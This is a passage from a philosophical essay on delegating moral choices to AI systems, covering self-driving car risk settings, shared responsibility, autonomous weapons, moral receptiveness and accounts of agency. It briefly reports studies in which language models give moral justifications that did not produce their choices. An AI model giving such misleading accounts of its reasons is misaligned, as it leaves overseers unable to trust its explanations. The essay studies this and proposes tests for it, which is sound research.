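Correlation doesn't change the averages, so it doesn't refute the risk-neutral policy, but it removes the near certainty of a better result that made caution look unreasonable. A different argument for the policy survives, based on the prospects of each person at risk. Suppose you will be one of the four accident victims but don't know which. If the team makes the certain rescue, your chance of survival is 25%. If it gambles, you have a three in four chance of being one of the three people it tries to save and then a one in two chance of rescue, which makes 37.5%. Since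 you will either live or die, caution can't secure a middling result, and even a very risk-averse person should want the higher chance. That chance doesn't depend on whether other rescues succeed or fail at the same time.

This also complicates the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. The principle favours the certain rescue when applied to the number of people saved, but the gamble when applied to one person's chance of survival. In the abstract of a July talk, Buchak (2026) closely links choosing under risk for another person to dividing benefits and burdens among people, so such a principle has to specify whose prospects count and how to combine them.

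The argument from each person's chances works best when anyone could end up in any of the positions. Staying in lane exposes the person at the roadside to a 0.3% risk, while changing lanes exposes each of two people in a car to a 0.1% risk. If most people who walk beside fast roads can't afford a car, the policies also divide the risk differently between rich and poor, which a count of deaths won't show.

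### Who may choose the setting

If a car is its user's proxy, the obvious solution is to let the user choose its settings. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an "Ethical Knob" with which the passenger would choose between moral approaches. The manufacturer would have to offer the choice and make sure the car followed it. Thoma adds that such cars should also have personal risk settings, because reasonable people differ about risk as well as values.

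Supporters of personal settings say a mandatory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on somebody is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Some choices clearly belong to the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people who agree about how much better one restaurant is than another, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance, and the other goes to the second restaurant, which takes reservations. An AI assistant that knew their tastes but not their attitudes to risk would choose badly for one of them. Developers could have the assistant copy its user's attitude, or they could let users pick from a menu of fixed attitudes, much as pension companies offer cautious and aggressive funds. One compromise is an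 agent that copies its user unless her attitude is unreasonable. For example, Clatterbuck and colleagues would not let a car imitate someone who likes to drive 30 mph over the limit.

A bad restaurant choice spoils the user's evening, but a car's setting puts other people in danger. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) asks whether someone choosing for another person may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to that person's. With a car, it is unclear who that person is, because deferring to the passenger may mean ignoring the pedestrian, who has at least as much at stake. Similarly, in the housing office, the caseworker's preference for safe choices should carry no special weight, because it is the applicants who will sleep outside if the ranking is wrong.

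Even people who care only about themselves may have reason to reject personal settings. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose objection Thoma discusses, argue that everyone might choose a selfish setting even though everyone would be better off if all cars had an altruistic one. Suppose that switching your car to the selfish setting lowers your yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 but adds a total of 3 in 100,000 to the risks of other people, spread among them. You are safer if you switch, whatever the others do. But if everyone switches, each person's yearly risk rises by 2 in 100,000, because the other cars add 3 and their own setting removes only 1. A mandatory altruistic setting would prevent this, so each driver would have a selfish reason to vote for it.

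The objection assumes that many people would choose the selfish setting. Bonnefon's surveys suggest this, but they asked about crashes in which somebody was certain to die. Krügel and Uhl asked about ordinary driving. Their participants saw a drawing of a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move the car sideways. The middle position had the lowest risk of a crash, and any crash would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers. They moved it about as far when they imagined sitting in it, even though leaving the middle made them more likely to die.

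This is encouraging but weak evidence of how people would set a real car. Participants risked nothing by moving a drawing, and the shift was only about two steps for each additional passenger. Of 4,104 people who started the survey, only the 1,807 who answered both comprehension questions correctly took part. Also, the trap that Gogoll and Müller describe requires only enough selfish people to make the roads more dangerous. How much participants would pay for the coin toss did not predict where they put the car, so a manufacturer that chose each buyer's risk setting by asking about their investments could misjudge how they want the car to drive.

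Thoma's own cases are not collective-action problems of this kind. One car's choice to change lanes doesn't affect the risks that another car faces later. As a driver, someone who hates the idea of killing two people therefore gets nothing from other drivers in return for giving up her preference. But if she also walks beside roads and travels in other people's cars, a policy that causes fewer deaths on average lowers her own chance of being killed. She then has a reason to accept it, provided she is about as exposed as everyone else.

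Another argument for personal settings appeals to liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and other powerful bodies should not impose one side of a dispute between reasonable people. One way to stay neutral is to let each person decide within her own area of life, and Thoma considers this a promising argument for treating systems as low-level proxies. She accepts that more people may die as a result. In her driving case, there would be about a hundred additional deaths if every driver chose to stay in lane. But the alternative would give governments and technology companies control over choices that used to be spread among millions of people.

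Letting each person decide works well for religion, because your worship doesn't stop me from practising mine, but less well for cars, because your car's setting affects my risk when I cross the road. Thoma describes another route to neutrality, looking for principles that everyone could accept from their own point of view. This suits traffic better because it gives pedestrians a say. It also matters which high-level agent looks for the principles, since a carmaker needs to please its customers, while a regulator is supposed to protect other people too.

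Morality generally allows people to favour themselves. For example, you may refuse to give up your life even if that is the only way to save five strangers. But a government must count every citizen's life equally. If it writes the rules for self-driving cars, it apparently has to forbid a car from protecting its passenger when that would kill five other people, even where the passenger would be allowed to protect herself.

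How much stricter the rule is depends on what the permission to favour oneself covers. Foot's distinction between duties to help and duties not to harm separates refusing to die for five people from killing five people in order to live. A driver who stays on the road instead of steering off a cliff to save others may be refusing a sacrifice, but one who steers into a crowd to escape a truck is killing people. Individuals probably have no right to kill in this way, so a state that bans it in software takes no right away from them. The conflict arises in the cases between these two, for example when a car could slightly reduce its passenger's risk by driving a little closer to a cyclist.

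A state might also treat citizens equally by letting them all favour themselves to the same degree, as it does when it lets anyone buy a heavy car that protects its occupants. That would be impartial in one sense, but it brings back the collective-action problem, because each buyer becomes a little safer by making others less safe. People without cars would bear the extra danger and get no protection.

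*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory settings. Without them, drivers and governments would not have to choose a moral theory, but the car must still do something when it meets the stumbling pedestrian, so the engineers who set its penalties would make the choice.

### Why responsibility is hard to share

Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what an autonomous system does. Thoma thinks the moral proxy problem challenges this view. Suppose designers build cars that stay in their lane because most drivers would. Across 100,000 incidents, about 300 people die instead of 200. If the public blames the designers for the extra deaths, the designers can reply that they were copying drivers, as a proxy for drivers should.

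Suppose that designers build software for a rescue centre that always gambles. One night it abandons a person the team could certainly have saved, the gamble fails, and four people die. The coordinator on duty can reply that this choice makes sense only as one of a great many, and that she would never have made it herself. Thoma's underlying principle is that anyone held responsible for a choice has a claim to have it framed from their own perspective. The software can follow only one rule, so it can't satisfy both the designers and the coordinator when their perspectives support different rules.

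The principle may be too strong. People often have to follow rules that make sense only across many cases, and we don't usually think this excuses them. A nurse who follows a hospital's rules for deciding which patients to treat first can justify what she did by pointing to the rules, even if they had a bad result that night. But she is responsible only for following the rules properly, while the hospital is responsible for what they require. Thoma's argument therefore allows responsibility to be divided, as long as somebody specifies who is responsible for what. It is much more damaging to the looser claim that everyone involved shares responsibility for the same choice.

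Clatterbuck and colleagues defend shared responsibility by arguing that an AI system and its human partners often act together. But they accept that a user may sometimes disown an action that is far riskier, or far more cautious, than any she could identify with. This fits Thoma's worry, because a system designed around total outcomes will sometimes take such actions. A user who knew the policy when she switched the system on has a weaker excuse, but many users have no say in the policy and no other system to choose.

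A system can also act on behalf of one group while another is responsible for it. Designers might do their best to copy users' values without giving users any control over the result. The system would then be the users' proxy, but Thoma suggests that most of the responsibility should still lie with the designers.

Luck is another reason to look beyond the individual user. Two people may own the same car with the same software and use it in the same way, yet only one of them meets the stumbling pedestrian. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of such a car should bear responsibility collectively. Thoma notes that holding the company responsible would also avoid the unfairness of blaming only the unlucky owner. Under either arrangement, that owner was still in the car and has to live with the memory. Thoma thinks that feeling responsible for a choice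 one could not control is a considerable burden. The caseworker may feel this burden about a family she turned away, even though the city set the priorities and she had eighty seconds for the file.

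## Whether it matters morally that a machine decides

Suppose the housing agent ranks applicants exactly as a careful caseworker with time to read every file would, so the same families get rooms. An applicant near the bottom of the list might still object that no person decided her case. If her objection is sound, delegating a decision can be wrong even when the outcome is no worse. If it isn't, the moral questions are how good the machine's choices are and who answers for the bad ones.

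Philosophers have debated this question mostly about weapons and cars, because those machines can kill. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) examines cases in which an algorithm, rather than a person, decides whether to harm someone and whom. She sets aside how many lives such systems might save and asks what else affects whether it is permissible to use them.

### A victim without a wrongdoer

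On most accounts, rights and duties come in pairs. Your right not to be run over corresponds to every driver's duty not to run you over. A driver who does so without justification breaches the duty and violates the right. This creates a puzzle when the driver is software:

1. To violate someone's right is to breach a duty owed to her.
2. Only an agent that can recognise other people's rights and act accordingly has duties.
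3. Existing AI systems can't do this.
4. In some cases, no human being has breached a duty either.

It follows that when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian in such a case, nobody has violated her rights, even though she had a right not to be killed and did nothing to lose it. Eggert calls the source of the problem "agency without duties", meaning that the system acts with a good deal of independence but lacks the duties that normally come with it.

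The fourth premise is easy to overestimate. Eggert notes the obvious reply that the people who designed the system or switched it on violated the pedestrian's rights. That is true of a carmaker that skipped its tests, and something similar is true of much of the housing case. The city owes every applicant fair consideration, and it breaches that duty if a missing page sends an applicant to the bottom of the list, even if nobody chose that practice. The puzzle remains only when everyone took due care and the machine still did something we would blame a human driver for.

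One could treat the deaths in these remaining cases as bad luck, like deaths from lightning strikes or shark attacks. Eggert finds this inadequate because people have a right not to be harmed, and handing the decision to a machine should not make that right irrelevant. She accepts that the pedestrian's death differs somewhat from one caused by a reckless driver, but it also differs from one caused by a trolley that the wind set rolling. Her objection partly assumes what it needs to prove, since anyone who calls the death bad luck denies that the machine wronged the pedestrian. But unlike a shark attack, the death followed from a company's choice to put the car on the road, so the victim has a complaint against someone even if the company was careful.

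Another answer is to give up the first premise. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, argued in *The Realm of Rights* that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be subject to moral constraints and so can't violate anyone's rights. Thomson's view is appealing in the case of machines because people whose rights have been violated usually have a stronger claim to compensation than people who have been unlucky. Eggert still doubts that the view can help. It would probably require a new category of agent that can breach duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them, and it is hard to see why such an agent should count as having duties at all.

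The remaining answer is to build machines that behave as if they had duties. Eggert bases it on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese. In a moral version by Mahi Hardalupas, the person receives moral problems and looks up what to do. A weapon could similarly follow a rule against firing at civilians without grasping that civilians have rights. Eggert objects that complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires while knowing that one could do something else. The proposal also leaves the original puzzle unsolved, because a weapon that killed a civilian would break a rule in its program without breaching a duty.

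### Moral receptiveness

The person in the room lacks what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which has three parts. The first is the capacity to perceive moral features as moral, for instance to see a child's illness as a reason to help and not just as an entry on a form. The second is the capacity to reason about such features, which includes weighing conflicting values, justifying the trade-off and coping with situations you haven't been prepared for. The third is the desire to get the decision right and scruples about getting it wrong.

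"Some things should be difficult," Eggert writes. A caseworker who turns a family away in January should find the decision hard even if another family needed the room more, because the family she refused has still lost something. Ranking that family ninetieth is no harder for the AI housing agent than sorting dates.

Eggert doesn't think receptiveness matters for every decision. It is acceptable for a machine to sort recycling, but someone awaiting a criminal sentence may have a decisive interest in having a human decide it. She doesn't say exactly where the boundary lies. She expects receptiveness to matter most in judgments about justice and in cases where innocent people must lose out, and allocating emergency housing involves both.

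She also argues that people have a basic duty to one another to entrust moral judgments, as far as they can, only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. She thinks this is why we would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge.

The example is persuasive partly because we expect a psychopath to abuse his position. To isolate Eggert's point, suppose that for ten years he has sentenced people just as a conscientious colleague would. Many people would still be uneasy about him. Their unease might be a response to a real wrong or just fear of what he will do next, and we can't tell which from the example.

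### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for objections to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. They argued that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if engineers could reduce such judgment to a list of instructions, which many philosophers think is impossible. John McDowell, for example, held that any set of moral rules, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that struck us as wrong.

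Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) replied that machines can also learn from large numbers of examples, without anyone spelling out the principles. Language models have since strengthened this reply. They can distinguish a threat from a joke even though nobody wrote down the rules for doing so, which means that an incomplete list of rules doesn't explain whatever they lack.

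Purves and colleagues had another objection that does not depend on how engineers build the machine. Imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country enters a just war against an enemy of that ethnicity, so he enlists, and he kills only enemy soldiers whom the rules allow him to kill. Most people think there is something wrong with sending him, although a better soldier would have killed the same people. Purves and colleagues think it would also be troubling to send a sociopath who feels nothing about killing. They argue roughly as follows:

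1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or at least the capacity to take something as a reason.
3. Machines don't have these mental states.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore can't choose its targets for the right reasons, which is a moral objection to using it.

Purves and colleagues don't claim that this objection is always decisive. If a weapon made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, that could outweigh it. They also accept an awkward implication for landmines. A mine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, whereas an ordinary mine doesn't choose at all. The objection therefore applies to the smarter mine but not to the ordinary one, which kills any child who steps on it. They reply that the smarter mine would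 still be an improvement because it would spare civilians. That is sensible, but it suggests that the objection has little weight when many lives are at stake.

Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the same point with numbers. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgment attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and often misreads the scene, while a machine without moral judgment does so 5% of the time. In a thousand attacks, preferring the soldier means accepting 150 more attacks on the wrong target so that the attacker can have the right reasons. We could hardly expect the people under attack to agree to that. But the example shows only that reasons matter less than a large difference in outcomes. If both made mistakes 5% of the time, the machine's lack of moral judgment could still justify preferring the soldier.

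Human soldiers may also fail to act for the right reasons, which is the test that Purves and colleagues set for machines. A weapon that can't act for good reasons can't act out of hatred either. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are morally preferable to regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, a concern about reasons would, by itself, favour human troops only if they were certain to act for the right ones.

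*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army medical study from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that American troops admitted to, or saw and didn't report, "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin relies mainly on this study to argue that engineers could build a robot that behaves better than the average soldier.

Eggert replies that if some people lack moral receptiveness, it only follows that they shouldn't make such decisions either. This is right as an ideal, but a city has to compare the agent with the caseworkers it can actually pay. A letter from a frightened mother could move the caseworker in the housing office, but she rarely has time to read one. If the city wants to benefit from her moral receptiveness, it has to give her time to use it.

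### Whether people can demand a human decision

These arguments concern the mind of whoever makes the decision. Another approach starts with what the affected person is owed. *Robots and Respect* accepts that the case for letting weapons choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with doing so. Skerker and colleagues try to explain this intuition by appealing to the rights of the targeted soldier.

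Skerker and colleagues compare soldiers to parties to a contract. By enlisting, a soldier gives up her right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and they do the same for her. She doesn't give it up to everyone, so a civilian who kills her may still wrong her. Skerker and colleagues argue that a person can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, and that bearing duties requires appreciating the value of human life. They doubt that a machine could appreciate this, because it can't fear death and has no life projects of its own. The soldier therefore hasn't given up her right to the machine, and the enemy officer who sends it against her wrongs her. They compare the officer to an accountant who may look at a client's financial records but may not pass them to another firm.

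One objection is that the machine must be either too simple to count as choosing targets, and so just a weapon, or so sophisticated that it is a moral agent to which soldiers could cede their rights. Skerker and colleagues reply that a machine could fall between the two. Combatants break the rules of war through bad moral judgment, but also through factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical ones, such as firing a moment too late. A machine that made fewer factual and practical mistakes could follow the rules better than a soldier without being a moral agent.

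Another objection is that the person who deploys the weapon makes the moral decision. Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, argues that an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be good at moral reasoning, because a conscientious officer can restrict it to situations in which it can recognise when killing is permissible. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly holds that such machines get their goals from people and can only malfunction, not commit war crimes. Skerker and colleagues answer that the officer still doesn't choose the targets.

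This answer is stronger when the officer leaves less for the weapon to decide. If she releases it for an hour in waters where the only vessels are enemy warships, she has effectively decided whom it may attack, much as she would by firing a missile. If she sends it into a town with instructions to find fighters, it makes judgments that she hasn't made.

The contract argument also depends on the disputed view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to fight. Skerker and colleagues say they want to explain why people find killing by robots repugnant, not to convince sceptics, and one of them reports finding it no worse to be killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

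The argument is hard to extend to civilian life because housing applicants haven't ceded any rights to caseworkers. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Skerker and colleagues cite, offers a better basis. He describes due process as essentially a right to question a rule, or its application to your case, and to appeal to informed human judgment. On this view, the applicant with a missing page could demand that a person reconsider her case, but not necessarily that a person produce the first ranking.

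### Different rules for machines and people

Even if a machine can't have duties, engineers have to give it some rules. Eggert argues that these should often differ from the rules that bind a person in the same position. Cars may have to be more impartial than their passengers, for example. Eggert also thinks the rules for autonomous weapons must be stricter than those for soldiers, because soldiers who kill innocent people sometimes have excuses, such as coercion or poor information, and a machine can't have an excuse.

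This last step doesn't follow, because an excuse reduces the blame for a wrong act without making the act permissible. The same rule could still apply to the soldier and the machine. Self-defence is a better example of how the rules might differ. A soldier at a checkpoint may be permitted to fire at a car that speeds towards her, because she could be killed if she waits to be certain that it is a threat. A robot guarding the checkpoint alone has no life to lose, so its designers can require it to wait.

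In Eggert's view, which she calls "double divergence", the rules for machines differ from the rules for people in the same situations, and the rules for cars differ from those for weapons. A car should minimise overall harm, while a weapon should attack only people who have made themselves liable to attack. She assumes that people are bound by the same principles of harming in war and in everyday life, but acknowledges that this is contested.

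The difference between autonomous cars and autonomous weapons may not be fundamental. Human drivers and soldiers also have different jobs, and the same principles can require different conduct from each. But Eggert is right that designers can't find the rules for a machine just by asking what a decent person would do in its place, because some of what that person is permitted to do depends on her having a life of her own.

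### The robot on the footbridge

Taking the human decision-maker out of a decision can also seem to make the rules more lenient. A common objection to pushing the heavy man off the footbridge is that whoever pushes him uses him as a means. Eggert suggests that using him this way is wrong partly because of what it does to him and partly because of what it shows about the agent.

A robot standing on the bridge arguably has no intentions, and pushing the man would not be evidence of its character, so the part of the wrong that concerned the agent is missing. If that part was what made pushing impermissible, it is permissible for the robot to push the man. Delegating the act would then make it permissible, even though it would be wrong for any person to do it. Eggert calls this the problem of "perverting permissibility".

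She does not endorse this result, but she points out that if the robot may push the heavy man, it is hard to explain why nobody may put it on the bridge. It is also hard to explain how anyone could be permitted to have a robot push him if no person may do so. She suggests relying on reasons that concern the potential victims, with rules such as "never kill civilians", because the man's right not to be thrown off a bridge doesn't depend on who throws him.

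Much of the wrong that seemed to disappear lies in what engineers chose before the robot reached the bridge. An engineer who programs it to push has decided to use the man as a means, and her absence from the bridge changes little. An engineer who tells it only to minimise deaths may never have thought about bridges, but she has given it an objective that permits using people's bodies whenever that means fewer deaths. This reasoning doesn't cover a robot that learns to push in a way no careful engineer could have foreseen. In that case, only the man's right explains why the push is wrong, which returns us to the puzzle of how something without duties can violate a right.

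A similar problem arises with bombing. Many people think that a pilot may destroy an arms factory while foreseeing that some nearby civilians will die, but may not kill civilians to demoralise the enemy. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, it may be impossible to tell which of these acts its action resembles, because nobody can see how it reached its decision.

Engineers could investigate this without settling whether the weapon has intentions, by running the decision again in a simulation with the civilians removed. If the weapon still attacks the factory, the civilians' deaths probably played no part in its choice. If it attacks a crowded market instead, the deaths probably did play a part. The test follows the idea behind double effect, since someone who wanted to spread terror would have to find other victims if these civilians were gone.

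### What language models do with moral reasons

Eggert, like Purves and colleagues, was writing about narrow systems, which do one kind of task, such as driving a car or identifying targets. A language model can read an applicant's letter, pick out what matters morally and explain how it weighed each consideration. So it at least appears to do things these philosophers thought machines could not.

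Researchers now distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. A model could do this because it can learn from the large amount of moral reasoning that people have written.

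The distinction matters even to someone who cares only about outcomes. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a paper in *Nature* in which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue that current tests don't prove moral competence. They say evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example in allocating organs for transplant. On this view, a machine's reasons matter because they help predict what it will do in untested cases.

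Some experiments bear on whether models can perceive moral features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) criticised earlier tests for using scenarios that already highlighted the moral features. It measured whether models could identify these features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgment and notice missing information. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than humans at finding them. This is worrying for the housing office, where an applicant may mention her violent ex-husband in passing on the third page of a letter about damp. But the study dates from June 2025, and newer models may do better. The result also shows a difference of degree, whereas Eggert claimed that machines can't perceive such features as moral at all.

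*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that a simple formula can identify moral categories, such as harm or fairness, from the numbers a model computes while processing text. The model therefore represents something about these categories, which is evidence against the idea that it only arranges moral words. However, information can be present in a model without affecting its decisions. The paper also cites evidence that these representations are brittle, including gaps between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments about particular cases, and justifications that shift with the apparent identity of the person asking.

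*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tests more directly whether the reasons a model gives match its choices. The researchers gave models six moral dilemmas and classified their explanations by stage of moral development, a scale from psychology on which appeals to universal principles rank near the top. The explanations fell at almost the same stages in every dilemma. The researchers suggest that this may be "moral ventriloquism", in which models reproduce the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. The stronger evidence for this is that some models justified low-stage choices with high-stage reasons, which suggests that the stated reasons had not produced the choices. The uniformity is weak evidence on its own, because someone with firm principles might also give similar reasons in every case.

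According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks for language models define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar think comparing a model's verdicts with human ones may not adequately test its moral reasoning.

None of these experiments measures whether a model wants to get a decision right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation and concern for others, but this conclusion depends partly on a view of what motivation and concern are, not only on test results. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes a more practical substitute: because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should build them to respond appropriately when people blame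 them. That could make the robots safer, but it wouldn't satisfy Eggert, who wants an agent that cares about doing right for its own sake. Whether people are owed a decision by such an agent is a moral question that no experiment on language models could settle.

The city could still find out whether its agent's explanations are accurate. Suppose the agent writes that it ranked a family near the top because they have a baby. As in the test for age bias, the city can rerun the file with only the baby removed. If this makes no difference in file after file, the explanations are misleading and the caseworker shouldn't rely on them. If the families consistently drop in the ranking, the agent's rankings respond to the reason it gives. Purves and colleagues would still deny that the agent acts for that reason, because they think acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or something like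 them.

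## What an agent is, and why inspection alone does not settle it

Philosophers who deny that machines act for reasons usually assume that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires. Other accounts of agency have weaker requirements. The housing agent meets the requirements of some accounts but not others, so calling it an agent, or denying that it is one, tells us little unless we know which account the speaker has in mind.

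### Acting on beliefs and desires

Raising your hand to greet a friend is something you do, but if a magnetic pulse to your brain makes the same hand go up, that is something that happens to you. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that philosophers of action mostly try to explain this difference.

On Donald Davidson's account, which many philosophers accept in some form, a movement is an action when a reason causes it. A reason combines a desire for some result with a belief that the movement will bring it about. For example, you raise your hand because you want to greet a friend and believe that raising it will do so. The reason also has to cause the movement in the right way. A climber may want to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought may unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. Elizabeth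 Anscombe proposed a test that doesn't mention causes. By her test, someone acts intentionally if she is in a position to answer the question "Why?" about what she is doing.

According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the view that agency requires deliberation and intentional action influenced computer science researchers in the 1990s who wanted to build systems that could reason about goals.

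Wong observes that philosophers have mostly discussed healthy adults. Everyone accepts that these adults are agents, so philosophers could start by asking which of an adult's movements are actions. With a machine, someone first has to show that it can act at all. The housing agent will answer Anscombe's question fluently, but its answer may have little to do with what produced the ranking. Philosophers also disagree about whether language models believe or want anything. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that Anandi Hattiangadi denied that they do at a symposium in May 2026. In her view, language models reproduce patterns in text, and behaving like agents doesn't show that they have the mental states behind agency.

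### Accounts that list features

Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted to know whether an organised group, such as a company, can be an agent, so their definition doesn't mention brains. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes it from their book *Group Agency*. An agent has three features:

1. It has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment.
2. It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
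3. It can process these states so that it intervenes suitably whenever the environment fails to match what it requires.

List and Pettit's example of an agent is a simple robot. Dai thinks a capable language model could qualify as one too. Its weights (the numbers set by training) and current activations represent the world. The user's prompt and any fine-tuning supply the motivation, and the model intervenes by producing text.

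Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a different list of criteria in 2004. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside trigger, whether or not a human approves each action. It is adaptable if its experience can alter the rules by which it changes state. Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a "level of abstraction", meaning a choice of which facts about the system to observe. A program that gets better at noughts and crosses looks adaptable to someone who sees only its moves, but someone who can also read the code may see a fixed rule for updating a table of scores.

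A system can also have more of one feature and less of another. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many different situations and restores them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it works out the expected value of each action from its likely outcomes, instead of repeating whatever has worked before.
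- Autonomy: the system can start its own behaviour. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: the system's pursuit of its goals affects the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and it has learned that one outcome can be useful as a step towards another.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this if the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them.

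Goal-directedness is the basic dimension, and a system without it is not an agent. A pocket calculator has none, because it does not keep seeking any particular state. Scores on the five dimensions are not added into a total, so system A has more agency than system B, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on all five and higher on at least one. A bee and a chess program may therefore be impossible to rank.

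Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also prefer a profile of capacities to a yes-or-no verdict on agency. Their profile has seven, including the capacity to learn from the gap between expected and actual outcomes. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its profile is.

Others think a threshold is worth keeping. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that people treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. In their view, we could trust language models to work alone if they were agents like us, and should keep fail-safes in place if they aren't. Their threshold requires that an agent's goals and actions always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and on those surroundings.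 They concluded that language models did not yet meet it, though adding memory and tools might change that. But their advice about fail-safes doesn't follow from the threshold. Banks require two signatures on large payments even though both signatories are agents, and a city would want fail-safes on its housing agent whether or not it met the threshold.

### Four systems compared

Applying the accounts to familiar systems shows how far they diverge. Some of these verdicts are open to argument.

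| System | Beliefs and desires | List and Pettit's features | Floridi and Sanders's criteria | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall thermostat | No | Arguably all three: a reading, a setting and a switch | Interactive only | A minimal goal and some efficacy, but no planning or reasons |
| Corporation | Disputed, because its staff have beliefs of their own | Yes | Yes, if observers look at the whole company | Strong goals and planning, but it acts only through its staff |
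| Chatbot | Disputed | Plausibly yes | Interactive, and adapts within a conversation, but waits for a prompt | A goal, but no autonomy or efficacy |
| AI agent with tools | Disputed | Yes | Yes, while it works on a task | Goals, efficacy and planning, with autonomy that depends on what starts it |

A chatbot's model can do more once engineers connect it to an email account, but it doesn't gain new beliefs. Someone who accepts the belief-desire account should therefore not treat how much a system gets done as evidence that it is an agent.

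List and Pettit's account seems to count a thermostat as an agent. Anyone who finds that absurd can reply that a bent strip of metal doesn't really depict the temperature, but then they have to explain how much depicting is enough. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, exclude the thermostat in a more principled way. They require an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes and to adapt when that relationship changes. If an electrician crossed the wires so that the signal for heat turned on the air conditioning, the thermostat would cool a cold room indefinitely, whereas a person would soon try the other switch. Miehling and colleagues credit a language model with a weak form of adaptation, because it adjusts to what has happened in the conversation without any change to its weights.

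### From agent to moral agent

A moral agent can grasp moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. List and Pettit add three conditions that an agent must meet before others can hold it morally responsible, and they consider the three sufficient as well as necessary:

1. Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
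2. Judgmental capacity: it has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to make normative judgments about the options.
3. Relevant control: it has the control that it needs to choose between them.

A thermostat in an old man's bedroom may save his life, but it can't judge that saving him would be good. By contrast, a heating company that discovers a dangerous fault in its thermostats faces a moral choice about whether to recall them. Its managers can collect evidence and debate what the company owes its customers, and the company can order the recall.

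Dai grants that a language model might meet all three conditions when it chooses between two pieces of text, but she objects that it controls little beyond that text. A chatbot that writes that one family should come before another has not given that family a room. Since she wrote in 2024, tools have let many systems act on more of their choices. An agent with permission to assign rooms can carry out its own ranking, and the city can grant that permission in an afternoon. It is harder to say whether the agent has the judgmental capacity. The experiments on moral competence leave this open, and Eggert's moral receptiveness would be an even higher standard.

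Dai also points out that a model could at most be responsible for single pieces of text, while many harms consist of patterns that no single text contains. Similarly, a caseworker answers for her own files, not for a bias spread across forty offices. But if forty offices ran copies of one model, the bias would have a common source, unlike with forty caseworkers. This makes it more natural to look for responsibility among those who built or bought the model.

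### Desires of one's own

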